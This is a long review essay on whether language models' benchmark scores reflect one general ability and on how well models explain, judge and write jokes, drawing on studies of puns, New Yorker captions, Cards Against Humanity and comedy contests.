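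A general factor could account for 65% of the variance here even though humour is almost entirely separate from it. The usual rules for counting factors wouldn't reveal this separation. One common rule keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than a single test does, which means an eigenvalue (λ) above 1. The second factor, which consists almost entirely of humour, has a λ of 0.98, so it is discarded. A stricter check, which keeps only factors larger than those found after shuffling each test's scores, would discard it too. Researchers need at least two humour tests to detect a humour factor.

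If humour instead correlated at 0.7 with the other tests, roughly as HumorBench did with some other benchmarks across nine models, its loading would be 0.85 and the first factor's share would be 81%. The share would rise by only 16 points, even though humour would go from nearly separate from the other abilities to mostly explained by the first factor. Without a humour test, the share would be 87% in both cases.

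### The size of the factor

In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that they started with 3,862 from a public leaderboard and removed the redundant ones. They expected to find distinct abilities like those psychologists find in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get a statistical model with those separate abilities to fit the data acceptably. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

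Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a larger share in a newer sample. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, a single factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. Krakauer found the largest share, 90%, but had scores on all five core benchmarks for only 19 models.

| Study | Models | Tests | First factor's share |
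|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 62% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

(The 62% comes from dividing the first factor's λ in Kearns's data, 11.70, by the number of tests.)

In people, the first factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in test scores. The higher figure for models does not show that they have more general intelligence than people, in the sense of more strongly correlated abilities, because the samples are very different. Kearns's models range from under 1 billion parameters to over 140 billion. Psychologists would find a larger general factor in people too if they gave the same tests to a group that included both toddlers and professors.

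Kearns describes a 2023 study in which Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors rather than one in the scores of 29 language models: language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The three factors were correlated, and the sample was too small for the statistical model to fit well.

Krakauer argues that the general factor has also been shrinking. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance in scores among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four released after that, when models that reason at length before answering arrived. Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first all improved their models in the same way, with larger networks and more data, and later began to specialise.

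The 64% is very weak evidence because it comes from only four models. By a rough calculation, four unrelated tests given to four models would produce a first factor that explains about 60% of the variance on average, because so few models can differ in only a few independent ways. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. The results for five benchmarks are better evidence. On those, the first factor's share fell from 92% to 77% between the first two of these periods, with seven models in each. When Krakauer pools all the models, the share on the four benchmarks stays above 90%.

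Krakauer also suggests that models trade one skill against another. After he removes the general factor, seven of the ten correlations among the five core benchmarks are negative, and the average is −0.24. But removing the factor produces most of this pattern by itself. If all five tests load equally on the factor, each model's remaining scores must add up to zero, so a positive score on one test has to be offset by negative scores on others. The average correlation would then be about −0.25 even if no skill came at the expense of another.

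After the general factor is removed, scores in competition mathematics still correlate positively with those in graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming. Researchers could check whether scores on several humour tests also remain correlated with one another.

### Where humour and emotion come in

Krakauer's core benchmarks don't test humour or emotion: they are MMLU (57 academic subjects), GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond. Ilić and Gignac took most of their tests from MMLU and sorted them into reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. Haznitrama and colleagues chose standard measures of models' intelligence and practical capabilities. These results therefore resemble the version of the example in which nobody gives a humour test, and they can't provide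 a counterpart to the 0.80 loading that MacCann found for emotional intelligence in students.

Kearns's data are more helpful because the 19 tasks include one on humour and one on sarcasm. They come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which earlier language models failed to beat the average person. In the humour task, "Ruin names", a model chooses the funny way to change one letter in the name of a film or musical act. For the band Whitesnake, the options are "whitesnape", "whitesnapke", "whitesnuake" and "mwhitesnake". In the sarcasm task, "Snarks", the model picks the sarcastic one of two nearly identical sentences.

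A model's size predicts its score on the humour task, "Ruin names", better than its score on any of the other 18 tasks. Size accounts for 52% of the variation in humour scores, compared with only 12% for a task about who is lying. Scores on the other tasks also predict humour scores well. Kearns used them to estimate each model's abilities, fitted the relation between those abilities and "Ruin names" scores on the bottom 80% of models for that task, and then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The error was about a fifth as large as when he used size alone. These results are what we would expect on the scaling view, and the opposite of the example in which humour correlates with nothing.

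It is less clear that the task measures humour. In the Whitesnake question, three of the four options are gibberish, and the right answer contains the surname of a character in *Harry Potter*. A model can find it by looking for the change that makes another recognisable name, without knowing why that might be funny. The models are also fairly old, since the leaderboard stopped taking submissions in March 2025. All of them are open models, which anyone can download.

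Samuel Paech introduced EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, in 2023. A model reads a short, emotionally charged dialogue written by GPT-4 and rates four emotions that a character might be feeling. Its score depends on how close the ratings come to a reference answer. Paech reported a correlation of 0.97 between EQ-Bench and MMLU scores among the models of the time.

This may mean that emotional skill is general, so whatever enables a model to answer questions about law and biology also enables it to recognise that someone is hurt. It may instead mean that EQ-Bench measures general skill. To do well, a model has to follow a dialogue, understand the instructions and produce four sensible numbers, and a weak model may fail at any of these before its grasp of feelings matters.

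Kearns explains that the standard way to check what a test measures is to see whether it correlates with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity), and does so more strongly than with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). EQ-Bench scores have a correlation of 0.97 with MMLU scores, so they could hardly correlate more strongly with another emotion test. But if emotional skill is part of a general ability, even a perfect emotion test would fail this check. Failing it therefore can't show whether EQ-Bench is a poor test of emotional skill or emotional skill is general. Developers might be able to find out by training a model further on emotional conversations alone and seeing whether its EQ-Bench score rises while its MMLU score stays the same.

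A later study, *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025), found a weaker link. It tested eight open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models' ranking on EQ-Bench correlated significantly with their ranking in dialogue games such as Taboo, where one player gets another to guess a word without using forbidden words. It didn't correlate significantly with their ranking on MMLU or BIG-Bench Hard. EQ-Bench may therefore measure something about conversation that question-and-answer tests miss.

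With eight models, though, two rankings have to agree on at least 23 of the 28 possible pairs for the result to be significant on a standard test, so a fairly strong relationship could easily go undetected. Momentè and colleagues call their analysis speculative. They also included only models that scored above 70% for following instructions. If EQ-Bench scores once correlated with MMLU scores partly because weak models couldn't follow either test's instructions, leaving out those models would weaken the correlation, as the second reading predicts.

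Abstract pattern recognition is the closest real counterpart to the worked example. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models Raven's matrices, in which one works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and picks the missing one. Scores on the image version had a correlation of 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, but 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of finding rules. One would expect this pattern from a separate ability, but the sample is tiny. With ten models, the true value behind the 0.09 could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, and the 0.87 comes from six models. The models also generally did worse with images than with text, so the low correlation may have more to do with how well they process images than with how well they find rules.

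### Why the correlations can mislead

To adjust for the general improvement of models over time, Krakauer estimated how fast scores on each benchmark rose, from 9 percentage points a year for MMLU to 34 for MATH. He then analysed only how far each model was above or below the trend. The first factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so improvement over time inflates the factor but doesn't account for most of it.

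Model size also accounts for some of the correlation between tasks. When Kearns controlled for the number of parameters, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The first factor's share of the variance fell from about 62% to 49%, which is within the usual range for humans. He concludes that the general factor in such studies largely reflects model size, and that the apparent general ability is an illusion.

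In the standard analysis, model size accounts for only 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. Kearns's preferred analysis takes size into account and allows for scores that level off near the top and bottom of the scale. In that analysis, the dominant factor splits into three, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But he reports almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%, when he allows for the levelling off and leaves size out, so the split can't be due to including size.

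It is also unclear whether researchers should control for size, since the scaling view predicts a general factor that tracks size. Controlling for it answers the narrower question of whether, of two equally large models, the one that is better at mathematics is usually better at jokes too.

Shared training data may also raise the correlations, since training on more of the internet probably means training on both more physics and more puns. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson similarly suggested that the general factor in people might arise because different tests draw on some of the same skills. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills, and every test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. Factor analysis will then find a general factor, even though the model or person has only a long list of separate skills.

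Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that researchers should measure how broadly a model performs and drop the assumption that a single trait called intelligence explains its performance. In their example, an engineer building a robot to play handball, badminton and polo can aim for good average performance across all three without supposing that the robot has "athletic intelligence". They define generality as a model's expected performance over a range of tasks. This definition is sensible, but an average can hide a missing ability just as a general factor can. If jokes make up 2% of the tasks, a model that scores 95% on everything else and zero on jokes still averages about 93%.

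While time, size and shared data tend to make correlations larger, comparing models of similar ability makes them smaller. Among all adults, for instance, height goes with success at basketball, but among professional players, nearly all of whom are tall, it predicts much less. If two tests have a correlation of *r* in a broad sample, and one then selects models whose spread on the first test is only a fraction *u* of the original, the new correlation is

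*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²),

assuming that the relationship is linear and equally noisy throughout. With an *r* of 0.8, halving the spread reduces the correlation to 0.55, and cutting it to a quarter reduces it to 0.32, although the tests measure exactly what they did before.

This affects any comparison that includes only the best models, which often score within a few points of one another. A low correlation between these models' humour and science scores would be weak evidence that the two abilities are separate. The same effect may also explain part of the decline Krakauer describes. He argues that the fall from 92% to 77% must reflect real differences between developers' methods, because models released within a few months of one another can't differ much by date. But the models' average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left the later models less room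 to differ on the easier tests. Krakauer notes that a benchmark becomes useless for factor analysis once the leading models approach its ceiling.

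## How well models understand jokes and judge what is funny

Correlations show whether models that score higher on other tests also score higher on humour, but all of the models could still be poor at jokes. To find out how much models understand, researchers compare them with people on the same jokes. Many have used *The New Yorker*'s caption contest, which supplies cartoons, thousands of captions for each, and readers' votes on which are funniest.

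In 2022, *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* set models three tasks based on the contest. The first was to pick a cartoon's caption from five options, four of which belonged to other cartoons. The second was to tell a winner or finalist from a caption that had done worse, and the third was to explain the joke. The best model that worked from the drawing itself was CLIP, a network that links images with text, after extra training on the task. It matched captions correctly 62% of the time, compared with 94% for people and 20% for guessing. People preferred the human explanation to the best machine-written one about two-thirds of the time. These results are now out of date, but researchers still use the matching task.

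### Cartoons, comics and memes in 2026

Liang and colleagues reran the matching task for their 2026 survey, along with six other tests of comics, memes and funny images. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, did best at matching captions, with 82.3%. The other ten models were all open, and the best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 61.8%, about the same as CLIP in 2022, although CLIP had been trained on the task. The survey doesn't include the newest closed models, so it doesn't measure how well the best systems of late 2026 would do.

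The best model was behind people on every task for which there is a human score:

| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Say who is the hero, villain or victim in a meme (ExHVV) | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Say whether an image is humorous (HumorDB) | 74.7% | 85.0% |
| Choose the moral of a comic (YesBut) | 84.7% | 91.3% |
| Choose the title of a comic (YesBut) | 83.3% | 97.5% |
| Match a caption to a cartoon (*The New Yorker*) | 82.3% | 94.0% |
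| Fill in a blank about a meme (MemeQA) | 60.4% | 81.9% |

These scores come from several different models. GPT-4o scored only 60% on HumorDB, a yes-or-no test, and eight of the open models beat it. Liang and colleagues conclude that understanding humour is not a single ability. The rank correlation between HumorDB and caption scores is only 0.32 across the eleven models, and it falls to −0.25 without Gemma-4-31B and InternVL3.5-38B, which did worst on both. Something probably went wrong when the researchers ran those two, because they scored about 13% at counting the characters in a comic, while much smaller models scored over 85%. With only nine models left, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.5, so this is weak evidence that spotting humour and matching captions are separate abilities.

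Extra reasoning had mixed effects, as it did on HumorBench. The version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons before answering scored 17 points higher than the ordinary version on detecting dark humour, but 4 points lower on matching captions and 12 points lower on memes.

### Puns that no longer work

Tests of explanation such as HumorBench contain only jokes, so they don't penalise a model that finds a joke in everything. Researchers from Cardiff University and Ca' Foscari University of Venice tested for this weakness in *Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025). They took 200 puns, half using a word with two meanings and half using a word that sounds like another, such as "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", where "dragon" sounds like "drag on". They replaced the punning word in four different ways to break the pun, then asked seven models, all from 2024 or early 2025, whether each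 sentence contained a pun. They also included 100 unrelated sentences with no pun.

The table shows how often two of the models called each kind of sentence a pun. Each model received the prompt that had worked best for it in earlier tests.

| Replacement | Example | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original pun) | dragon | 93% | 99.8% |
| Similar sound | brag gone | 68% | 90% |
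| Synonym of the punning word | wyvern | 63% | 75% |
| Random word | tick | 43% | 58% |
| Synonym of the hidden phrase | prolong | 41% | 65% |
| Unrelated sentence | | 1% | 15% |

A model that answered "yes" also had to name the two words that made the pun. GPT-4o did worse when the prompt also asked for the words' meanings, and explained 51% to 76% of the altered puns, depending on the replacement, as if they still worked. One model explained the "wyvern" sentence as a play on "wyvern" and "wizen", which means to shrivel.

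Five native English speakers examined 80 of the wrong answers from each of three models. For GPT-4o, 66 of the 80 relied on a meaning that nothing in the sentence supported, and 50 paired words that neither sound nor look alike. Only 9 gave a word a meaning it doesn't have. GPT-4o therefore usually gave words their correct meanings but made up the connection.

Cardiff University's *Why the long interface?* (2025), a press statement about the study, says that models' success on unfamiliar puns can drop to 20%, much worse than the 50% expected from guessing. This comparison is misleading because none of the altered sentences is a pun, so a model that always answered "pun" would score 0% on them and 100% on the originals. The fair measure is the average of the two scores, which would be 50% for random guessing. GPT-4o averaged 70%, with 46.5% on the altered puns and 92.8% on the originals, and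 R1 averaged 64%. Both models could tell working puns from broken ones to some extent, but they mistook far too many broken ones for puns. José Camacho-Collados, one of the researchers, overstates this weakness when he says in the same statement that the models' understanding of puns is "just an illusion".

Some of the broken puns still bring the original to mind. GPT-4o said that "German sausage jokes are just the sausage" was a pun on "the sausage" and "the wurst". It had found the missing word but wrongly treated the joke as intact. Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that models repair puns in this way, and acknowledge that the training data probably included many of the originals. The study has no human score for comparison. The researchers asked people whether altered sentences were accidental puns, but dropped the question because the answers were so inconsistent.

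The models also relied on stock phrases. In an older collection of puns that many researchers had used, 171 of the 173 test sentences with one of six common patterns, such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest", were puns, so a model could classify these sentences almost perfectly by recognising the pattern. Zangari and Marcuzzo built a new set in which half the sentences had the pattern but no pun, such as "I used to be a comedian, but my life became chaotic." When GPT-4o labelled a sentence a pun, it was right 98% of the time on the older collection but 80% of the time on the new set. A study of an earlier system, *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023), had found that ChatGPT could explain puns that fitted a pattern it had learned but not other puns.

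Relying on patterns was a much bigger problem for a narrow system. Zangari and Marcuzzo trained RoBERTa, a far smaller language model, on 1,071 examples from the older collection. They scored it with

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of its "pun" verdicts that are correct and *R* is the share of real puns that it finds. On the older puns, RoBERTa scored 92.5% and GPT-4o at best 93.0%. On puns that the researchers had newly collected or written, GPT-4o still scored 87%, but RoBERTa fell to 64%. Half of the new sentences were puns, so a system that called every sentence a pun would have a *P* of 0.5, an *R* of 1 and an F1 of 67%. RoBERTa did slightly worse than that. This is only one attempt at a narrow system, but it had learned to recognise a collection of puns, and very little of what it learned applied to others.

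### From puns to the news

Puns may also be the easiest jokes to explain. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* used 150 jokes of each of four types: puns on a word with two meanings, puns on words that sound alike, Reddit jokes that need only common knowledge, and Reddit jokes about particular people or events. Eight models from 2024 and early 2025 wrote explanations for all 600. A researcher scored each explanation from 0 to 5 for accuracy and for completeness, and counted it as good if it got at least 4 for both.

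One of the jokes about events refers to a craze in 2018, when teenagers dared each other to eat Tide Pods, capsules of toxic laundry detergent. According to the joke, Tide could afford to advertise at the Super Bowl thanks to its new market in teenage snacks. The full-size versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama all mentioned the craze, but their smaller versions did not. GPT-4o Mini gave the plausible but wrong explanation that teenagers are messy eaters, so their families need more detergent.

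Puns on a double meaning were the easiest jokes for nearly every model. Puns on similar sounds were harder, probably because the models learn from written text, which shows how words sound only indirectly. The researchers report that jokes about events were the hardest, as they had expected. But their statistical analysis suggests that the topical references made little difference, and that most of the difficulty came from moving from puns to the more varied jokes that people post online. It estimates the effect of each type on the log odds of a good explanation as 0.583 for puns on a double meaning, −0.511 for general Reddit jokes and −0.574 for topical ones. The odds were therefore about 3.2 times as high for these puns as for the topical jokes, but only about 1.07 times as high for the general jokes as for the topical ones.

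The size of the model mattered more than the type of joke. Larger versions had about 5.5 times the odds of giving a good explanation, which would be expected if explaining jokes takes a lot of general knowledge. The study's main weakness is that one of its authors scored all 4,800 explanations. Two students rescored 320 of them and agreed with the author about 80% of the time on whether an explanation was good. That is enough agreement to trust the large differences, but not one as small as the difference between the two kinds of Reddit joke.

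### Predicting what a player finds funniest

A model could explain every one of these jokes and still not know which ones people like. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested models' sense of what is funny with Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete the sentence on a black card with a phrase, often an obscene one, from a white card. In an online version, a player sees one black card and chooses the funniest of ten white ones. Between January and March 2026, the researchers gave 4,947 of these rounds to five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played every round twice, with the white cards in a different order.

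The models chose the same card as the player between 13% and 18% of the time, with Claude doing best. Choosing at random would give 10%. A simple rule did better than any of the models, matching the player 19.1% of the time. It ignored the black card and picked whichever available white card players had chosen most often in 84,110 other rounds. A more elaborate program, which also used the text of both cards, reached only 19.8%.

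The rule had an unfair advantage because it used data on what players of this game like, and the models had no such data. The models also had to choose a card immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Even so, a list of popular phrases should beat the models only if players care more about the phrase itself than about how well it completes the sentence, or if the models are poor judges of that fit.

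The researchers couldn't measure how often two players would choose the same card, because their data contain only one player's choice for each round. Without this figure, nobody can say whether 18% is a bad score. Suppose that a share *p*ᵢ of players would choose card *i*. Two players then agree with probability Σ*p*ᵢ², and the best possible predictor, which always picks the favourite, is right with a probability equal to the largest *p*ᵢ. If 28% of players prefer one card and 8% prefer each of the other nine, two players agree

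0.28² + 9 × 0.08² = 13.6%

of the time, and no predictor can do better than 28%. In that case, the models match a player at least about as well as another player would. But if 60% prefer one card and the rest are evenly divided, two players agree 38% of the time and the models are much worse than people. The elaborate program's 19.8% shows only that the average ceiling is at least that high.

The missing figure also makes the study's most striking result harder to interpret. Pairs of models chose the same card between 21% and 45% of the time, far more often than any model agreed with the player. Fettach and colleagues suggest that models have converged on a shared sense of humour that differs from people's. But in the first example above, five models that matched the crowd's taste exactly, always choosing the players' favourite, would agree with each other every time and with a single player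 only 28% of the time. High agreement between models may therefore mean only that an individual player's choice is hard to predict.

The content of the chosen cards is better evidence that models and players differ in taste. Every model except GPT-5.2 chose cards with bodily humour 31% to 40% of the time, compared with 21% for players. Players chose cards about politics and society 14% of the time, and the models 6% to 8%. The researchers suspect that safety training steers models away from such subjects. They found no sign that the models' taste was much closer to that of some groups of players than others, though they had too few players to detect small differences.

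Some of the models' choices had little to do with taste. DeepSeek favoured the third card and Grok the last. When the order changed, each model chose the same card again only 50% to 63% of the time. A statistical model that used only the position and topics of the white cards, and ignored the black card, could predict 36% of Grok's choices but only 17% of GPT-5.2's.

### Training a model on an audience's votes

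If models lack information about what an audience likes, giving them that information should help. Zhou, Chen and colleagues tested this on *The New Yorker*'s caption contest in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025). They showed GPT-4o a description of a cartoon and two captions, one that readers had ranked in the top ten and one ranked between 1,000th and 1,009th, and asked which was funnier. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and earlier work had reached about 67% accuracy.

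The researchers first corrected the descriptions of the drawings, which GPT-4o had written. Of the 379 descriptions, 89 contained errors, including one that described a snake swallowing a calf-like animal as a turtle facing a snake. Correcting them raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70% to 73%, so at least a little of its apparent lack of taste came from misreading the drawings.

Next, they gave GPT-4o explanations of the captions. Explanations written by OpenAI's o1-preview raised its accuracy to 76%, while GPT-4o's own lowered it to 71%. A humour expert had judged that over 85% of the o1-preview explanations captured the joke. Even with these explanations, GPT-4o did only as well as a model that could judge 52% of the pairs and guessed the rest. Telling it to judge as various kinds of *New Yorker* reader also made little difference.

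Training a model directly on readers' votes worked. The researchers trained it on votes for 279 cartoons and tested it on 100 others, where it chose the more popular caption 82.4% of the time. They write in the abstract that this matches world-renowned experts, but in the text they also give a figure of 90% for experts.

The experiment is some evidence against the argument that a machine that is never amused will struggle to choose between new jokes. The model did fairly well on the 100 test cartoons, although it had seen no votes for them. But the captions came from the same contest and the same kind of reader as the training data, and telling a top-ten caption from one ranked around 1,000th is much easier than picking the best of ten good ones. A harder test would be to train the model on *New Yorker* votes and then have it predict the choices of Cards Against Humanity players.

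### Whether explaining and judging come apart

The popularity rule for white cards predicted players' choices better than five general models, even though it doesn't use the text of the jokes and so can't explain them. A system can therefore judge jokes without understanding why they are funny, at least when the same phrases recur and past votes have been counted. The rule would be useless for a new caption, so it doesn't show that a narrow system could judge humour in general.

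The evidence that a model can explain jokes well but judge them badly is less direct. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, o1-preview wrote the good explanations but GPT-4o did the judging, so the experiment doesn't show that one model was good at explaining and bad at judging. It does show that a correct explanation of each joke isn't enough to tell which one readers prefer. Explanations of why two captions work needn't cover which one is fresher, or which one *New Yorker* readers are tired of.

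Understanding a joke and judging how funny it is are still connected. Good explanations improved GPT-4o's judgement by three points, while its own weaker explanations reduced it by two, which suggests that misunderstanding a joke makes it harder to judge. But the larger gain came from the votes, which contain no explanations. Much of what a model lacks when it judges badly seems to be knowledge of a particular audience, which people also lack when they tell jokes to strangers.

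## How well models write jokes

In 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke 1,008 times, and more than 90% of the answers were versions of the same 25 jokes. One that came up often was about a scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field. They concluded in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* that the jokes weren't hard-coded but mostly weren't new. That version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, so the figure is out of date. It also doesn't measure how many jokes the model could write, because a model that starts each conversation afresh has no record of the jokes it has already told. A person with no memory of earlier conversations would probably repeat a few favourites too.

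### Why models repeat themselves

A punchline has to be unexpected but make sense in hindsight, whereas a model learns to predict the likely continuation of a text. Ajayi and Mitra (2026) say in *HumorGen* that these two goals inherently conflict. *Getting Serious about Humor* (2024) proposes a similar explanation for why models of its time struggled to write jokes but could remove humour from a text better than crowd-workers. Removing it only requires replacing the unexpected word with a likely one.

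A punchline can surprise a listener and still be fairly predictable for a model that has read thousands of jokes. But a set-up often has one stock punchline and many fresh ones, each of them rare. Suppose the stock punchline has a probability of 10%, 500 fresh ones have 0.1% each, and duds make up the remaining 40%. A model that always chooses the most likely punchline will give the stock one. If it instead samples in proportion to the probabilities, it will give a fresh one half the time, but a dud 40% of the time.

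Developers then train most chat models further on people's preferences between answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this narrows the output because people tend to prefer familiar text even when it is no better. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability of joke *y* before this training and *f*(*y*) be how good people think it is. If raters also give a bonus for familiarity, the reward is

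*r*(*y*) = *f*(*y*) + α log *p*(*y*),

where α is the size of the bonus. The training maximises the reward but penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities, with a strength β. The best solution makes the new probability of each joke proportional to

*p*(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(*f*(*y*)/β).

Because the exponent on *p*(*y*) is greater than 1, common jokes become more common. For example, if three equally good jokes start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, an exponent of 3 changes these to 78%, 17% and 5%.

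Zhang and colleagues also offer a remedy that requires no new training. The user asks for five jokes with a probability for each, instead of just one joke, and the model then draws on more of what it learned. In their creative writing tests, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse.

For a joke-writing contest, Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026, *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*) had Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 write a total of 50 jokes for each prompt by listing associations and combining them. They removed near-duplicates and chose a winner with a statistical model of readers' preferences, which compared the jokes on 17 features such as wordplay and exaggeration. They think models can already write plenty of plausible jokes, and that the hard part is finding the one the audience will like best.

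*SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest. Each joke had to meet a condition, such as relating to a recent headline or using an unusual pair of words, so that memorised jokes would be useless. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), which describes another entry, includes examples. For a headline about the EU's botched attempt to regulate AI, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that the robot uprising was on hold because "the killbots have to click Accept All Cookies before firing." For the words "hammer" and "laptop", GPT-5 wrote about someone who laid out soap and a towel for a "clean install", but GPT-5 then ruined the pun by explaining that the phrase refers to software.

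According to the MWAHAHA Competition's *Results* page, website visitors and paid raters chose the funnier of two jokes. Among 37 teams, Tikhonov and Ivanov's system ranked first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. But the organisers' entry, Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts, tied for first in every part of the contest. Most of the elaborate systems did only marginally better, with overlapping confidence intervals.

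Writing many jokes and selecting one therefore brought little measurable benefit, perhaps because the selection was poor. When Tikhonov and Ivanov trained a preference model on votes from Reddit, it predicted 83% of other Reddit votes but only 51% to 52% of the choices in two other collections, which is about chance. They had hoped to adjust their system to the contest's voters, but the rules didn't make this possible.

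### Comparisons with people

The contest compared machines only with each other, so it can't show whether they are as funny as people. In *How funny is ChatGPT?*, Gorenz and Schwarz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and ordinary adults the same three tasks: inventing a funny meaning for an acronym, filling in a blank, and writing a comic insult. Raters who didn't know who had written each joke scored the model's jokes above those of 63% to 87% of the human writers, depending on the task. In a second study, raters found its satirical headlines about as funny on average as real ones from *The Onion*, which employs professional writers.

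*One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (Wu, Weber and Müller, 2025) compared captions written for popular memes by people alone, by people with a language model's help, and by the model alone. Online raters gave the model's memes the highest average scores for humour, creativity and how much they would want to share them. But among the top-rated memes, people working alone made the funniest, and people working with the model made the most creative and shareable.

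Beating the average person is a much weaker result than matching a professional. Most people aren't very funny when a researcher asks them for a joke, so a model that is always mildly amusing will beat them on average. Professionals write far more jokes than they perform and drop the ones that fail when they try them out, so their audience hears only the best. In the meme study, the model's best memes did worse than people's best.

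Sakabe and colleagues compared models' replies with human replies of varying popularity in oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players give a funny reply to a topic. They took 200 topics, half text and half images, from two websites where people submit replies and vote on them. For each topic, they chose the human replies with the most votes, an average number and the fewest, and asked three models for one reply each. They also included a deliberately serious reply from GPT-4.1 and a popular reply to a different topic. Four native Japanese speakers rated each reply from 0 to 4 for funniness and five other qualities, including empathy, which here meant how relatable the reply was.

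| Reply | Funniness | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.62 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.05 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 1.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 1.83 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4.1, serious | 0.98 | 2.02 |
| Human, different topic | 0.68 | 0.73 |

For one topic, players had to tear up a coupon and say one line. The top human reply was "A funeral director shouldn't say things like, 'See you next time!'" GPT-4.1's reply was a question about whether this meant zero calories now. Raters gave the human reply 3.00 for empathy and the model's 1.25.

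Sakabe and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is a lack of empathy, because they fell furthest behind the top human replies on that measure. Gemini was 0.56 points behind on empathy, a larger gap than on novelty, clarity, relevance or intelligence. But the average human replies were 0.52 points behind the top ones on empathy, and only 0.05 ahead of Gemini. Being relatable therefore seems to distinguish excellent replies from ordinary ones, whoever wrote them. GPT-4.1's serious replies were also more relatable than its jokes, so it had trouble being relatable and funny at once.

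The top human replies had an advantage, because each was the favourite among at least 10 submissions on one website or 100 on the other, while each model had one attempt. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If a writer's judgement has a correlation of *r* with the audience's, choosing the apparent best of ten jokes should raise the score by about

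1.54 × *r* × *s*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the jokes' scores. For Gemini's replies, *s* was 0.70. With perfect judgement, Gemini could raise its average from 1.80 to about 2.88, well above the top human replies. But the highest correlation between any of the three models' funniness ratings and the human ones was only 0.27, which would raise the average to about 2.09.

Both estimates are probably too high, because part of the variation comes from the raters and the topics. Ten attempts at one topic are also likely to be similar, and choosing between similar jokes gains very little. A model benefits from writing more jokes only if they vary and it can judge which are good.

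### Comparisons with professionals

Besides the study of *Onion* headlines, there is at least one other blind comparison with professional material. In *The Roast of GPT4o*, Lemmens, Genette and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate snippets from Comedy Central's celebrity roasts and from roasts written by GPT-4o. The ratings did not differ significantly, and people were not very good at guessing which snippets a machine had written, even though GPT-4o kept reusing certain phrases. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two were equally good, especially as the researchers call the study exploratory. Written snippets also leave out the comedian's delivery, which is a large part of a roast.

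Professionals who have used models to write comedy are less impressed. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski and colleagues held workshops with 20 comedians who already used AI in their work. Many found the models helpful for structure or a first draft but thought the jokes were bland, and one compared them to cruise-ship comedy from the 1950s. The comedians also complained that safety filters blocked dark or sexual material and some writing from minority points of view. They were judging models from 2023. They also knew that a machine had written the jokes, so they might have been harsher than a blind audience.

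Professional judges would also give unreliable results unless there were many of them. In *Navigating the Joke Space*, Amir, Ngo and colleagues (2026) had three professional comedians rate jokes by GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4 to test automatic measures of originality. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports that the comedians' agreement about originality across 240 jokes was only 0.19, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Whether a model appears to match a professional could easily depend on which comedian is judging.

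There seems to be no published blind test of a model from the second half of 2026 before a live audience or against professional comedians. The call for a Spanish-language contest, IberLEF's *HAHA at IberLEF 2026*, raised the question of whether people can identify computer-generated humour and listed its event for 22 September. Even a good result there would not show that a model can keep a live audience entertained for an hour.

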